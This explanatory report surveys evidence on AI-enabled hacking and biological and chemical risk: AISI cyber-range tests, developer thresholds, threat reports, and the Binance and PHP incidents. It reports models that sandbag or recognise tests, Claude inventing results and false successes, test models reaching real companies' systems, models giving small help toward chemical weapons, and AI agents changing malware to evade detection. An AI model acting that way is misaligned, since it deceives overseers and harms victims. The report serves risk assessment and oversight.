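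According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the best models completed just over 10% of apprentice-level tasks in early 2024 and 50% in 2025. No model could complete any expert-level task before April 2025. A year later, Anthropic's Mythos Preview succeeded at such tasks 73% of the time.

AISI also estimates the length of task that a model can complete 80% of the time, measured by how long the task takes a specialist. For one set of tasks, it timed specialists on over a third and used specialists' estimates for the rest. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model from 2025, that length was 16 minutes.

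In November 2025 AISI estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had revised the figure to 4.7 months, counting from late 2024 (*How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*). The revision raises the implied growth from about 2.8-fold a year to about 5.9-fold. Leaving out any single model kept the estimate between 4.1 and 5.0 months. METR's results for ordinary software work imply a similar doubling time of 4.2 months.

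Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then beat even the faster trend, but AISI couldn't tell by how much because both models succeeded at nearly all the longest tasks. Only six tasks would take a specialist eight hours or more, and the longest would take 12. AISI had also capped how much text each model could process per task, which kept the scores comparable over the years but understated what the newest models could do.

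An exercise tests one skill at a time, but a real intruder has to string many steps together. AISI builds cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks for testing attackers and defenders. In a range called The Last Ones, the attacker starts with access to a small company's network and needs 32 steps to take it over, which AISI thinks would take a person about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes the first complete success, in April 2026. Mythos Preview finished the attack in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model.

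A later version of Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts. It also finished Cooling Tower, a range with industrial equipment that the earlier version had failed to complete, in three of ten. If all 32 steps of The Last Ones were equally hard and independent, a model with a 90% chance of completing each step would finish about once in 30 attempts. Finishing three times in ten would take about 96% at each step, and six times in ten about 98%. Small gains in reliability can therefore turn a model that almost never completes a long attack into one that usually does.

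Neither range had defenders, and there was no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once someone had given it access, and that nobody could yet say how it would do against well-defended ones.

Some sceptics thought Anthropic had exaggerated. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, described one of their arguments in a June 2026 review of the public evidence: GPT-5.5 did about as well as Mythos Preview on a range of hacking tests, yet its launch did not lead to a catastrophe. This is a good reason not to treat Mythos Preview as uniquely dangerous, but a weaker reason to think this level of hacking ability is harmless, because criminals need time to put a new tool to use and OpenAI's safeguards may have stopped some of them.

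### The December 2026 result

AISI's hardest range so far, Zero Energy, represents the network of a fictional company that does commercially sensitive research. Unlike AISI's earlier ranges, it has no planted way in for the attacker to find. AISI spent five months designing, building and securing it with help from SpecterOps, a security company. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. AISI gave each model one goal, to gain administrative control of the research division's computers, and no advice on how to do it.

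AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) covers those two OpenAI models and an older one, GPT-5.6 Sol.

| | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.2 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful runs | None | 11 of 11 completed | 12 of 12 |
| Median time to succeed | – | 42.6 hours | 15.4 hours |
| Median cost of using the model | – | $429 | $168 |

In one run, GPT-6.2 Astra needed only 5 hours and 18 minutes and about $50, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). The two successful models formed hypotheses about the defences, ran experiments to check them, and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen models do on its earlier ranges. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that it had expected the range to hold out for much longer.

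In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues found that AI systems had only limited ability to carry out attacks on their own. That finding is now out of date. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) attributes the change to rapid progress in the few months since April.

The test was still easier than a real attack in several ways. AISI switched off the safeguards that normally limit the models' help with hacking, so the results don't show what a member of the public could get the models to do. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that the computers had automatic protection but no security team, human or AI, to notice the intrusion and respond. It also reports that one of Windows' built-in protections was off because it worked badly with the simulation software, and that the computers lacked the most recent security updates.

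A setup error also meant the models could reach protected internal services without first breaking into the company's outer machines. The result is therefore good evidence that the models can complete the later stages of such an attack, but it shows little about the first stage.

In other ways a real company might be easier to break into. It has employees who can fall for a fraudulent message and usually some old equipment that nobody has updated, and Zero Energy had neither. AISI also thinks that a larger budget, better supporting software or a person steering the model could improve the results. Zero Energy also left out cloud services, which most organisations now rely on. It is hard to say whether these differences make a typical company easier or harder to break into than the range.

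GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all twelve runs. Even allowing for luck, its true success rate on this network is very probably above 75%. But all twelve runs attacked the same network, so they are much weaker evidence about how often the model would succeed on others.

The lack of defenders may be the most important limitation. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, compares GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol on short tasks that each test a single skill. GPT-6 Astra succeeded at all the simulated network attacks, against 94% for the older model, and at all the tasks that involved finding and exploiting flaws, against 85%. It was hardly any better at evading detection, scoring 52% against 51%. An intruder who takes 15 hours and sets off alarms may lose access before reaching the goal if defenders are watching.

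In Irregular's tests, success on short tasks was also a poor predictor of success in a long attack. GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded at 94% of the short network attacks but failed every attempt at Zero Energy.

Irregular saw no successful attacks by GPT-6 Astra on what it called fully hardened targets. AISI got a different result on Zero Energy, which it also describes as hardened, but the word has no fixed meaning, and AISI's range had the weaknesses that Zorz lists. The two tests suggest that GPT-6 Astra can defeat a network that follows much of the standard advice but not yet one with every protection in place.

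Published benchmarks can also mislead because a model's score may depend on the age of the flaws tested. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of the ability to exploit software flaws. noze's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that it scored 39% on a version that used only flaws from the previous three months. Descriptions of the older flaws may have been in the model's training data, or the newer flaws may simply be harder. The 39% is probably the better guide to the danger for companies that install updates promptly. The 100% is more relevant to a hospital or water company that hasn't updated its equipment in years, because an attacker needs only the old flaws.

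### What counts as a dangerous level of hacking ability

Developers turn test results into decisions by setting thresholds in advance. OpenAI rates a model's hacking ability as "Critical", its top level, if the model can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help. A model also gets this rating if it can plan and carry out entirely new attacks on well-defended targets when given only a general goal. OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra "Critical" at its launch in November 2026. AISI said its own results supported the rating for both Astra models.

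Other companies might reach a different decision from the same evidence. Anterola and colleagues compared the policies of three leading developers in July 2026. OpenAI's thresholds depend on what a model can do, while Google DeepMind's depends on how much extra harm the model would cause. A model could therefore reach OpenAI's second-highest level without crossing Google DeepMind's threshold, for instance because few attackers would have access to it. Anthropic used to list hacking as a category but postponed setting a threshold for it. It dropped the category in February 2026, though it still tests models for hacking ability.

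How long such an ability stays with a few companies depends partly on how quickly open-weight models catch up. In tests during 2025, AISI found that these models were 6 to 10 months behind the frontier in hacking. It later found a smaller gap, even though the best closed models had advanced quickly up to February 2026. With a lag of six months, people could download a model as capable as GPT-6.2 Astra by about May 2027. AISI warns that the past gap doesn't predict whether open-weight models will repeat the most recent jumps. AISI's test was unrealistic for hosted models because it had no safeguards, but it would be realistic for an equally capable open-weight model whose user had removed its training to refuse.

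Testing itself carries some risk. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that models under test reached real companies' systems in July 2026, and that AISI had a similar incident while testing Anthropic's Mythos 5. AISI found no resulting real-world harm but decided to add live monitoring and tighter network controls.

### Biology

Models overtook specialists on written biology questions before they became good at hacking. AISI wrote more than 280 open-ended questions on subjects such as experimental design and laboratory techniques. People with doctorates in relevant subjects scored 38%. The best models passed them in early 2024 and by 2025 scored roughly 61%, about 1.6 times the specialists' score.

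Such questions mostly test knowledge people have already written down. The Virology Capabilities Test, which SecureBio helped to create, comes closer to testing tacit knowledge. Its 322 questions present practical problems of the kind virologists meet in the laboratory, often with a photograph, and call for the explanation or the next step. Its creators tried to choose questions that nobody could answer with a simple web search. They reported in 2025 that virologists with internet access averaged about 22% on questions in their own specialities. OpenAI's o3 scored about 44%. Most of the forecasters surveyed by Williams and colleagues had expected AI to pass this test only after 2030.

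AISI obtained a similar result with its own troubleshooting questions, on which specialists scored 44% and the best models of 2025 scored about 83%. Models did worse than specialists on questions that included pictures of laboratory work until the middle of 2025, but they now do better on those as well. Other AI models marked the answers, and AISI says it is still working on how to check that such marking is accurate.

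The specialists' low scores make the comparison less impressive than it sounds. A virologist who gets 22% on a written test can still run a laboratory, because real work allows time to look again at a culture, repeat a step or ask a colleague. The test also rewards breadth, where models are strongest, while a virologist who has spent a career on one group of viruses may be weak on another.

The novices in Active Site's study used models from the generation that was outscoring specialists on tests, but they hardly ever completed the core sequence. A high test score is therefore weak evidence of what a beginner could do with the model's help.

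Writing a plan for an experiment is harder than answering questions about one. AISI asks models to write detailed instructions for dual-use laboratory procedures and scores them on a ten-point scale, where a score below five means at least one essential part is missing. It also had people try some of the instructions in a laboratory to check that plans with good scores were workable. Models first produced workable instructions in late 2024. When AISI asked 2025 models to create a complete genetic design on a computer, they could find the data they needed in public databases but had trouble putting it together correctly.

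### How developers judge the biological and chemical risk

Anthropic assesses chemical and biological weapons together and has two thresholds. A model crosses the lower threshold if it could significantly help people with basic technical training make and use a known weapon capable of catastrophic damage. It crosses the higher one if it could help a group with moderate resources, perhaps including experts, develop a new weapon that might do far more damage than COVID-19.

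Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 was one of the models that received extra protections in 2025 because their developers could not rule out that they could help novices. Anthropic called this a precautionary decision. "Cannot rule out" is a much weaker claim than "can", though news reports often blur the two. A company that adds protections whenever it cannot rule out such help will sometimes act too early, but acting too late is usually worse when the harm could be catastrophic.

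Anthropic's February 2026 *Risk Report* focuses on Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic rated the risk from known weapons as "very low but not negligible" and the risk from new ones as "low risk, but with substantial uncertainty". It judged that Opus 4.6 could not yet help even well-resourced groups produce new weapons.

Two months later Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. According to *CB Threat Models*, a set of online notes on the company's assessments, Anthropic thought the model had probably crossed the lower threshold. It could give specific, usable information that saved even experts a good deal of time. Anthropic still rated the risk from known weapons as "very low but not negligible".

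The model itself had become more dangerous, but the rating had stayed the same because it describes the risk that remains after safeguards. Anthropic screened requests as they arrived, checked customers who asked for exemptions, and took steps to prevent theft of the weights. The rating therefore applies only to a model that Anthropic hosts and protects, and an open-weight model with the same abilities would deserve a higher one.

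It also depends on the safeguards being in place. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed that contractors had held 133 million chats with its models while the filters against biological weapons were off (The Next Web, *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*). Anthropic used one of its models to search the chats, and the model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. More than half came from Anthropic's own teams, and most of the others came from people whose job was to test the safeguards. Staff read the remaining 62, along with a sample of the tests, and found no clearly concerning misuse.

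That is moderately reassuring about what happened, although the model that did the first search may have missed something. It is less reassuring about the assessments, because Anthropic acknowledged that before April 2026 a malicious person could probably have got a job with one of its contractors. For a time, then, there was a way past the safeguards that its low rating depended on.

Developers write these assessments of their own products, though outsiders contribute some of the evidence. SecureBio, for example, helped develop several of the biological tests that Anthropic used on Mythos Preview, according to the online notes *SecureBio*. But Anthropic chooses which tests to run, writes the threshold, and decides whether the results cross it.

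### Specialised design tools

Besides chatbots, AI systems called biological design tools matter for biological risk. They learn from data such as genetic sequences and protein structures instead of mainly from text. Researchers use them to predict a protein's shape or to propose a new protein with a useful property, for instance in a vaccine.

RAND and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, rated 57 leading tools in their *Global Risk Index for AI-enabled Biological Tools* (2025). They considered how much each tool could contribute to misuse and how easily people could obtain it. They put 13 in the group that most needed attention, and eight of those were fully open.

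The index helps governments decide which tools to examine first. It ranks tools by specialists' judgements about capability and access, so it does not estimate how likely an attack is. Nobody tested whether a person could do more harm with a given tool than without it. Such a tool also produces only a design, which someone with laboratory skill would have to make and test. Most computer-made designs fail at that stage, even in legitimate research.

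For now, these tools probably help trained biologists far more than novices, who would not know which tool to choose or how to interpret its output. They are therefore more relevant to Anthropic's higher threshold, for new weapons, than to the lower one. General-purpose AI agents could change this by operating the tools for novices, and testing an agent or a tool alone would not show what the two can do together.

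Safeguards for chatbots also don't transfer easily to design tools. Universities and small research groups build many of these tools and publish them so that other scientists can check and extend the work. These groups have no staff to monitor users, and they can't ban users from a tool that anyone can download without an account.

### Chemistry

The best-known result about AI and chemical weapons came in 2022, before ChatGPT. Urbina and colleagues, who worked on finding new medicines, reported that software like theirs could also propose toxic molecules. Such software normally predicts toxicity so that researchers can avoid it. When the team looked for toxicity instead, the software suggested tens of thousands of molecules within hours. They published the general conclusion to warn other chemists, most of whom had never thought of their work as a security risk.

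Turning a list of predicted molecules into a weapon would take much more work. The software estimates how toxic a molecule is from its resemblance to known chemicals, so some of the predictions will be wrong. Urbina and colleagues didn't make any of the molecules. An attacker would have to work out how to make one, obtain the ingredients, survive the work and find a way to expose people to the result. Attackers can also use poisons that are already known, as Aum Shinrikyo did with sarin, which chemists had known about since the 1930s. The study is therefore better evidence that drug-discovery software is dual-use than that AI makes a chemical attack likely.

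The few newer tests cover general-purpose models. AISI has a set of chemistry questions to match its biology set. People with doctorates scored 48% on the chemistry questions, and models took longer to reach expert level there than in biology. By late 2025, AISI judged that models outperformed specialists in both subjects, including on questions about failed experiments. The questions cover ordinary chemistry, so high scores show that a model would make a good laboratory adviser, but not how much it would help with a weapon.

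Anthropic gives chemical and biological weapons a single rating, but says its early tests and safeguards focused mainly on biology because the possible consequences were worse. Readers can't tell from the combined rating how much of the evidence is about chemistry.

No large laboratory trial seems to have measured how much AI helps novices with chemistry. Active Site's trial and the pilot at Los Alamos were both in biology. This gap matters because, in Danzig's view, written instructions help more in chemistry than in biology. If he is right, written tests should also predict practical success better in chemistry. Controls on ingredients still hinder attackers, but a test of a model's knowledge can't measure how well those controls work.

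There is also some evidence about whether models will help when asked, as distinct from whether they can. Anthropic disclosed in February 2026 that, in tests where they operated a computer, Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 sometimes knowingly supported efforts to develop chemical weapons "in small ways", according to Axios' *Claude could be misused for "heinous crimes," Anthropic warns* (2026). The models' training to refuse failed in these cases, but this doesn't show that the help was any good, or that the person asking couldn't have found the same information elsewhere.

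### What the tests leave out

A test can underestimate a model if the testers don't draw out its full ability. AISI spent two weeks improving the software around one model, including its instructions and tools, and the model's score on a set of hacking tasks rose by nearly 10 percentage points. With the improved software, the model also needed only about 13% as much computing to reach a level of performance it could achieve with the ordinary version. Outsiders can make the same kind of improvements after a model is released, so a pre-release result is closer to a minimum than a maximum.

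Tests of a model also leave out human intent. In AISI's ranges, the model attacked because researchers told it to, so the results can't show how many people would give that instruction. AISI also did not measure how much the Astra models would help a human hacker, so the uplift remains uncertain even for hacking.

Models can sometimes detect that they are being tested, so a model might also distort the result by doing badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. AISI found that models could sandbag when told to, including open-weight models several generations behind the frontier. As of its *Frontier AI Trends Report* in late 2025, it had not caught any model sandbagging unprompted. Its detection methods worked less well on complicated tasks, perhaps because genuine mistakes are more common there and look much like sandbagging.

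Sandbagging would undermine reassuring results much more than alarming ones. A model can't break into a network by pretending to be weak, so AISI's conclusion about Zero Energy holds whether or not the Astra models realised the company was fictional. But Anthropic's judgement that Opus 4.6 could not help to produce new weapons would be too optimistic if the model had held back in the relevant tests. Anthropic considered this possibility in its February report and argued that its models do not have consistent dangerous goals that would lead them to deceive their testers.

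Tests of whether a model will refuse are harder to interpret, because a model that recognises a test could refuse more or less often than it would in real use. It might refuse a dangerous request because it suspects a test, and later grant the same request to a real user. It might also go along with an attack on a simulated company because it recognises that nobody will get hurt.

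## Misuse observed on systems in use

The best public evidence of how many people try to misuse AI models, and what they try to do with them, comes from threat reports, in which AI developers describe users they have caught. Laboratory tests can't provide this information. Most published cases involve fraud, propaganda or hacking, but in September 2026 Anthropic also disclosed five cases in biology.

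### How a threat report is made

According to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence*, the company's investigators get leads from automatic detection tools, staff who enforce its rules, intelligence partners and public sources. They review the activity to learn what the user was doing and, where the evidence allows, who the user was. The company then bans the accounts, improves its safeguards and, when relevant, shares what it learned with governments and other companies. It publishes some of the cases.

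Careless attackers are easier to catch than careful ones, so careful attackers are underrepresented in observed misuse. Suppose 900 careless and 100 careful attackers use a model, and its developer catches 90% of the careless ones and 10% of the careful ones. The developer would catch 810 careless attackers and 10 careful ones. Careful attackers would make up 10% of all attackers but only about 1% of those caught.

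Some misuse leaves the developer little evidence. Certain services keep no record of conversations, and an attacker who steals a company's access to a model looks to the developer like that company. Nobody monitors an open-weight model that a person runs at home. People who fear detection have a reason to use open-weight models, so the most cautious attackers may not appear in any company's reports.

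Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers misuse that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Anthropic chose the most notable and novel cases and says they aren't typical, so readers can't use them to estimate how common misuse is. The report also covers weapons software and unauthorised distillation, which are relevant mainly to the risk from rival states.

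Anthropic is also reporting on its own product. A company may prefer to keep quiet about attacks it failed to stop, but it can also gain from publishing dramatic ones, which make its models look powerful and its staff look alert. Outsiders can check some of the hacking claims because Anthropic published technical traces that victims can look for in their own records. The biology claims can't be checked this way, since Anthropic withheld the names of the people, institutions and countries involved.

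### Espionage and extortion

In the espionage case, Anthropic caught a group with at least one Russian-speaking member. It thinks the group is probably Midnight Blizzard, which Western governments link to Russia's foreign intelligence service. The group targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe, including ministries, embassies, think tanks and arms manufacturers. It stole email from at least eight organisations, the software for a drone's vision system from a manufacturer, and more than 300,000 national identity records from a government agency in North Africa.

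The group used AI at every stage. Claude helped draw up lists of targets, build the group's software and sort hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data, and carried out parts of the break-ins under human direction. People chose the targets and stepped in mainly to revise the instructions for the automated work.

When security products began to recognise the group's malicious software, AI agents altered it until the products no longer detected it. Anthropic argues that, "at least in theory", this means defenders can no longer slow an attacker down by learning to recognise its tools. Defenders can also watch for suspicious behaviour inside a network, which is harder to disguise than software. In Irregular's tests, GPT-6 Astra was hardly better than its predecessor at evading detection.

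Anthropic says Microsoft had described the same method of theft in July 2026. This supports Anthropic's account, because Microsoft can see attacks on its customers' computers without relying on Claude's records. However, only Anthropic could see how much of the work Claude did.

The criminal case involved several suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group that steals data and threatens to publish it unless the victim pays. They took more than a terabyte of data from one technology provider, including millions of payment card records. They also reached systems at an airline that held tens of millions of passenger records. They told an energy company that they could control the electric-car chargers in its customers' homes. This claim, which may have been a bluff, is the only sign of possible physical damage in the case.

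The affiliates worked quickly. One of them used AI agents for nearly all the work of breaking into a software supplier and taking data belonging to about 200 of its customers. In another attack, the intruders went from a single stolen credential to full control of the victim's cloud systems in about three hours, too fast for a security team that checks its alerts once a day to stop them.

Operators often gave the AI a general goal and left it to work out how the victim's systems were arranged, which the operators may not have understood themselves. In such cases the AI comes close to replacing the operator's general competence, rather than helping with only one stage of the attack. Anthropic believes such campaigns would have needed many skilled people only a year earlier. But ShinyHunters already had a record of large thefts, so the case is better evidence that AI made an experienced group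 faster than that it turned beginners into experts.

A third case fits the claim about skill better. A French-speaking activist, apparently working alone, attacked European political parties, news organisations and think tanks for a month and took about 140,000 records that included people's political opinions. But nobody knows what the activist could have done without AI.

### How much of the work AI did

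Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) had described a similar way of working ten months earlier. A group that Anthropic believes the Chinese state sponsored targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of break-ins. It estimated that AI did 80% to 90% of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved the important steps. In one example, the AI worked for one to four hours, and a person then spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results.

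That percentage describes how the group divided its work, not how much uplift AI gave it. Suppose one person with AI can do what ten people used to do, so that AI does 90% of the work. A government that already employs ten hackers can save nine salaries or attack ten times as many targets. With AI doing the same share of the work, a lone criminal who could never have recruited nine others can carry out attacks that were previously impossible for them, which adds a new attacker.

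Claude was also unreliable in the 2025 campaign. It sometimes invented results, claimed to have obtained passwords that didn't work, and presented public information as a discovery. People had to check its reports, which limited how much it could do unsupervised. By September 2026, Anthropic was finding the same style of attack among criminals and lone individuals as well as states.

None of the hacking cases in the September report involved Anthropic's strongest models, Fable and Mythos. Anthropic says these models' safeguards greatly reduce harmful hacking. The attackers it caught used weaker models than those that completed AISI's simulated attacks in 2026.

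Google described a comparable case in the same month. Lee (2026), a South Korean lawyer, says in the column *Record 8.4 trillion won withdrawn without authorisation* that an intruder in a cloud system used AI to plan, build and carry out a mass theft of login credentials in under six hours. Anthropic reported a similar speed for ShinyHunters. The pattern is less likely to be peculiar to Claude or its users because two companies noticed it, but Google also had reason to select a striking case.

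### A study of 832 banned accounts

Selected cases can't show a trend, so a larger set of accounts is more useful. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analyses 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. It uses summaries of each account's activity and includes only accounts with enough detail to classify.

Most of these users wanted help preparing an attack. About two-thirds (560) used Claude to develop malicious software, while 54 (6.5%) used it to move deeper into a network after breaking in. Over the year, their use shifted somewhat from preparation towards work inside a victim's network.

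Guru and colleagues gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100 by adding points for the threat the user posed, the model's contribution and the actual or possible harm. The share of accounts with at least a medium score rose from 33% in the first six months to 56% in the second.

Guru and colleagues added the points instead of multiplying them so that they would still notice someone who makes dangerous software by accident. They note that the score measures how concerning a case is and doesn't predict whether an attack will succeed. The rise from 33% to 56% therefore doesn't mean that successful attacks became 1.7 times as common.

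They also accept that better detection may explain part of the rise. It could explain all of it only if Anthropic had become about two and a half times better at catching riskier users relative to the rest. That would be a large improvement in six months, so some of the change is probably real. But it was measured among the people Anthropic caught and could describe in detail, who may not resemble attackers in general.

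Attackers' skill made little difference to the range of techniques they used. The least skilled tried about 16 on average and the most skilled about 20, according to Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year's worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026), a summary of the study. Anthropic thinks AI is doing technical work that novices couldn't do themselves. That is plausible, but the study didn't compare them with similar attackers who lacked AI. Ready-made hacking programs already let unskilled people use techniques they didn't understand, so the gap between novices and experts may have partly closed before chatbots existed.

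### Five cases in biology

The five biology cases involved working scientists, and Anthropic did not claim that any of them intended harm. It withheld identities partly because naming the scientists or their laboratories could put them in danger.

| Subject of the research | What the user wanted from Claude | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| A mosquito-borne virus | Help with a grant application for work at a military institute | Safeguards blocked the requests; Claude later helped to edit related research papers |
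| Bird flu | Help over several weeks with planning, data analysis and writing | Safeguards confined the work to Anthropic's weakest models |
| The virus family that includes smallpox | A complete grant application | Claude drafted it in about an hour |
| Animal venoms | A catalogue of venom molecules and software to design new ones, with medical aims | Mostly not blocked |
| Toxins | Computer redesign of toxins and progress reports for a state programme | Mostly not blocked |

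Anthropic banned the accounts it linked to these cases. In the first case, the person who ran the service the scientists used to reach Claude returned within days. The service also began sending other companies' models the requests that Claude would refuse, so its users could continue their work and Anthropic could no longer see all of it.

Claude's known contribution was mostly planning, analysis and paperwork. In the bird flu case, Anthropic judged the help limited and largely clerical. The scientists already had training, and some evidently had laboratories, so AI saved them time more than it supplied missing skills. These are real examples of AI helping experts, a group neglected in laboratory trials, but nobody measured how much faster the work went or whether it got any closer to a weapon.

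### Why intent is hard to establish

Biology is dual-use, so the same experiment can serve a vaccine programme or a weapons programme. Learning which changes make a virus more dangerous can help health officials recognise a natural strain that has begun to change in the same way, but it can also show someone which changes to make. Requests may be worded the same way in either case, and a person with harmful plans has good reason to describe them as medical research.

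Even the scientists may not know what their work is for. Anthropic gives the example of the Soviet organisation Biopreparat, where most researchers thought they were doing basic or defensive science, so an honest answer from one of them would have misled an investigator.

The scientists in Anthropic's cases concealed their locations, but this is weak evidence of a weapons programme. Anthropic doesn't offer its models in their countries, so a cancer researcher there would have to do the same. When Anthropic searched 30 days of activity linked to institutions in hostile states, it found about 35 research projects, most of them ordinary civilian science.

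Other details are more worrying. The work on the mosquito-borne virus was meant for a military institute, and the toxin researcher told Claude to keep the substances' identities vague in progress reports. Both details could still be innocent, since armies study diseases that threaten their soldiers and a state research programme may want to hide its results from competitors.

Outside experts who reviewed the report before publication were alarmed. Volz's *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* quotes Andrew Weber, a former US assistant secretary of defence, calling the users "state-sponsored biological weapons developers". Susan Monarez, a microbiologist and former head of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, saw the report as real-world support for the fear that malicious people were covertly using AI to develop pathogens.

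Weber's description goes further than the published evidence. Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat investigations, told Volz that the company doesn't know whether the work for the military institute was meant for weapons, though he found it concerning that such an institute was trying to make a virus more dangerous. *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) reports Anthropic's conclusion that the cases showed scientists linked to hostile states doing dual-use research and getting around its access controls, but weren't evidence of an imminent biological threat aided by Claude.

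Kaelber, who uses AI in bioengineering, thinks AI already lets moderately skilled people alter existing viruses in ways that once required an expert (*How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses*, 2026). In Kaelber's view, AI can't invent a wholly new virus or replace the materials and services needed to make one.

Kaelber's evidence comes mostly from specialised design tools. In 2022, about one in 1,000 computer-designed proteins attached to its chosen target. By 2025, about half did. Other design tasks remain much harder, but this example shows how a small team, with far fewer designs to test, could come to do work that once needed a large one. Much of this work happens outside chatbots, where a company like Anthropic wouldn't see it.

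### The Binance theft

The public learned about two events in October 2026 mainly from victims and independent security researchers, so these events can serve as a partial check on threat reports. In the first, North Korean hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance.

Many people assumed that AI was responsible for the Binance theft. Within about a day, Sinkewicz (2026) reported one expert's warning in *Expert warns of 'AI hacking bloodbath' following massive Binance cryptocurrency theft*. On 2 November, Lee wrote that nobody had confirmed the use of AI, but thought it likely because the hackers had beaten one of the world's best exchanges.

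Binance published its first account the next day. The operation had begun in June, and the hackers had used a fake job interview to reach an engineer's computer. Ori Segal, who runs a company that makes software to detect suspicious activity in video calls, said in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* that only one part was new. The hackers had taken over one of Binance's internal AI tools and used it to help reach two more engineers' computers. Segal said none of the other steps required an AI model.

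Segal argues that the hackers didn't need AI for those steps. They might still have used it, for instance to write convincing messages, and no public evidence rules this out. But the theft shows that the size of an attack is a poor guide to AI's role, because skilled people with months to prepare can steal billions by familiar methods. Attributing the whole $6.3 billion to AI would greatly overstate its marginal risk.

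Other commentators described a broader trend. Changpeng Zhao, Binance's founder, said that AI was helping attackers and that the crypto industry suffered three or four hacks a day (Ingham 2026, *Crypto industry hit by three or four hacks a day*). Roberts (2026, *Binance will survive the $6.3 billion hack*) predicted that AI would soon make such thefts much worse. Both claims could be true even if AI contributed little to this theft.

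The hijacked tool belonged to Binance and already had access to its systems, so the hackers didn't need a suspicious account of their own. This leaves a gap in threat reports, because a developer that looks for malicious customers could easily miss an intruder who is using an honest customer's AI.

### The PHP flaws

AI played a clearer part in the second event. On 21 October 2026 the maintainers of PHP, a programming language used by about 70% of websites, released an emergency fix for two serious flaws that affected every version since 2012.

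People had come close to finding the problem without AI. In 2024 five specialists spent 57 days checking parts of PHP, largely by hand. They found two related flaws but treated one as only a way to crash a server, as one of them recalls in Tolmo's *We can now find flaws faster than anyone can fix them*. A PHP developer later noticed signs of a deeper problem, but nobody could turn it into a working attack, so other repairs took priority.

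*PHP2Shell* (Pearlman, 2026) reports that in August 2026 researchers at the security firm Calif found a flaw in software that most of the web relies on, with help from GPT-5.6 Sol. The same OpenAI model failed every attempt at AISI's hardest simulated network, so a model that can't complete a long attack alone may still help specialists find serious flaws.

The two investigations make an unusually good before-and-after comparison because they examined the same defect. Tolmo reports that three teams independently built a working attack within six weeks in 2026, so Calif's success wasn't just the luck of one talented team. However, AI wasn't the only difference. The 2024 team used a test computer that happened to hide the worst damage, and it was checking software to a deadline rather than trying to build an attack. Tolmo also sells automated security testing, so it benefits if people believe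 that checking by hand is no longer enough.

Word of the PHP flaws leaked before the fix was ready, and many security specialists expected mass attacks. *PHP2Shell 'more complicated than expected to exploit', BSI says* (Constantin, 2026) reported that there had been millions of attempts to exploit the flaws by 22 October, but German, Dutch and Japanese officials knew of none that had worked. Most of the published attack programs worked only in ideal laboratory conditions, according to experts cited in *Reports of PHP bug exploitation attempts grow as experts downplay viability* (Greig, 2026).

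By 26 October, the confirmed successes were on decoy servers that a researcher had set up to make the attack easy, according to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*. Two security companies, Sophos and Palo Alto Networks, had withdrawn reports of real break-ins. Two days later, Corvin (2026), in *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network*, reported that hackers linked to China had used the PHP2Shell flaws to break into a network with US government links and had compromised 24 firewalls. Targeted attacks had therefore probably begun by late October, but no one had yet reported mass exploitation.

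Later accounts disagreed about how serious the episode was. On 30 October, Whittaker judged in *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over yet* (2026) that the world had largely averted a wave of mass hacks. A few days later, Ferreira described the attack as ravaging servers in *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* (2026). In December, Irei asked in *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026) whether the industry had overreacted.

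The lack of mass attacks in October has at least two possible explanations. The flaws may have been too hard to exploit across many servers with different setups, which would mean that finding a flaw with AI is still far from enough to cause a catastrophe. Or the warnings may have led enough people to install the fix in time.

The October reports also came too early to be conclusive. They appeared within days of the PHP fix, whereas WannaCry spread two months after Microsoft had fixed the flaw it used. The security firm Trail of Bits said it had built, within days, a version of the attack that worked reliably on ordinary servers, but it did not release it. A hostile team might later build one too, which would expose servers whose owners had still not installed the fix.

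## Evidence that AI helps rival states

A state can benefit from foreign AI in four ways. Its officials and engineers can use another country's models over the internet, as the suspected Russian spies caught by Anthropic did with Claude. Its companies can copy those models through distillation or theft. The state can also download open-weight models, or buy, rent or smuggle chips to train its own. Most of this looks like ordinary software work, research or trade, so it is much easier to show that it happened than that it made the state more powerful.

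| Route | Evidence that it happens | Evidence that it adds to a state's power |
|---|---|---|
| Using a foreign company's model | Account records that point to a state institution | A working system, finished sooner than the same team could have managed alone |
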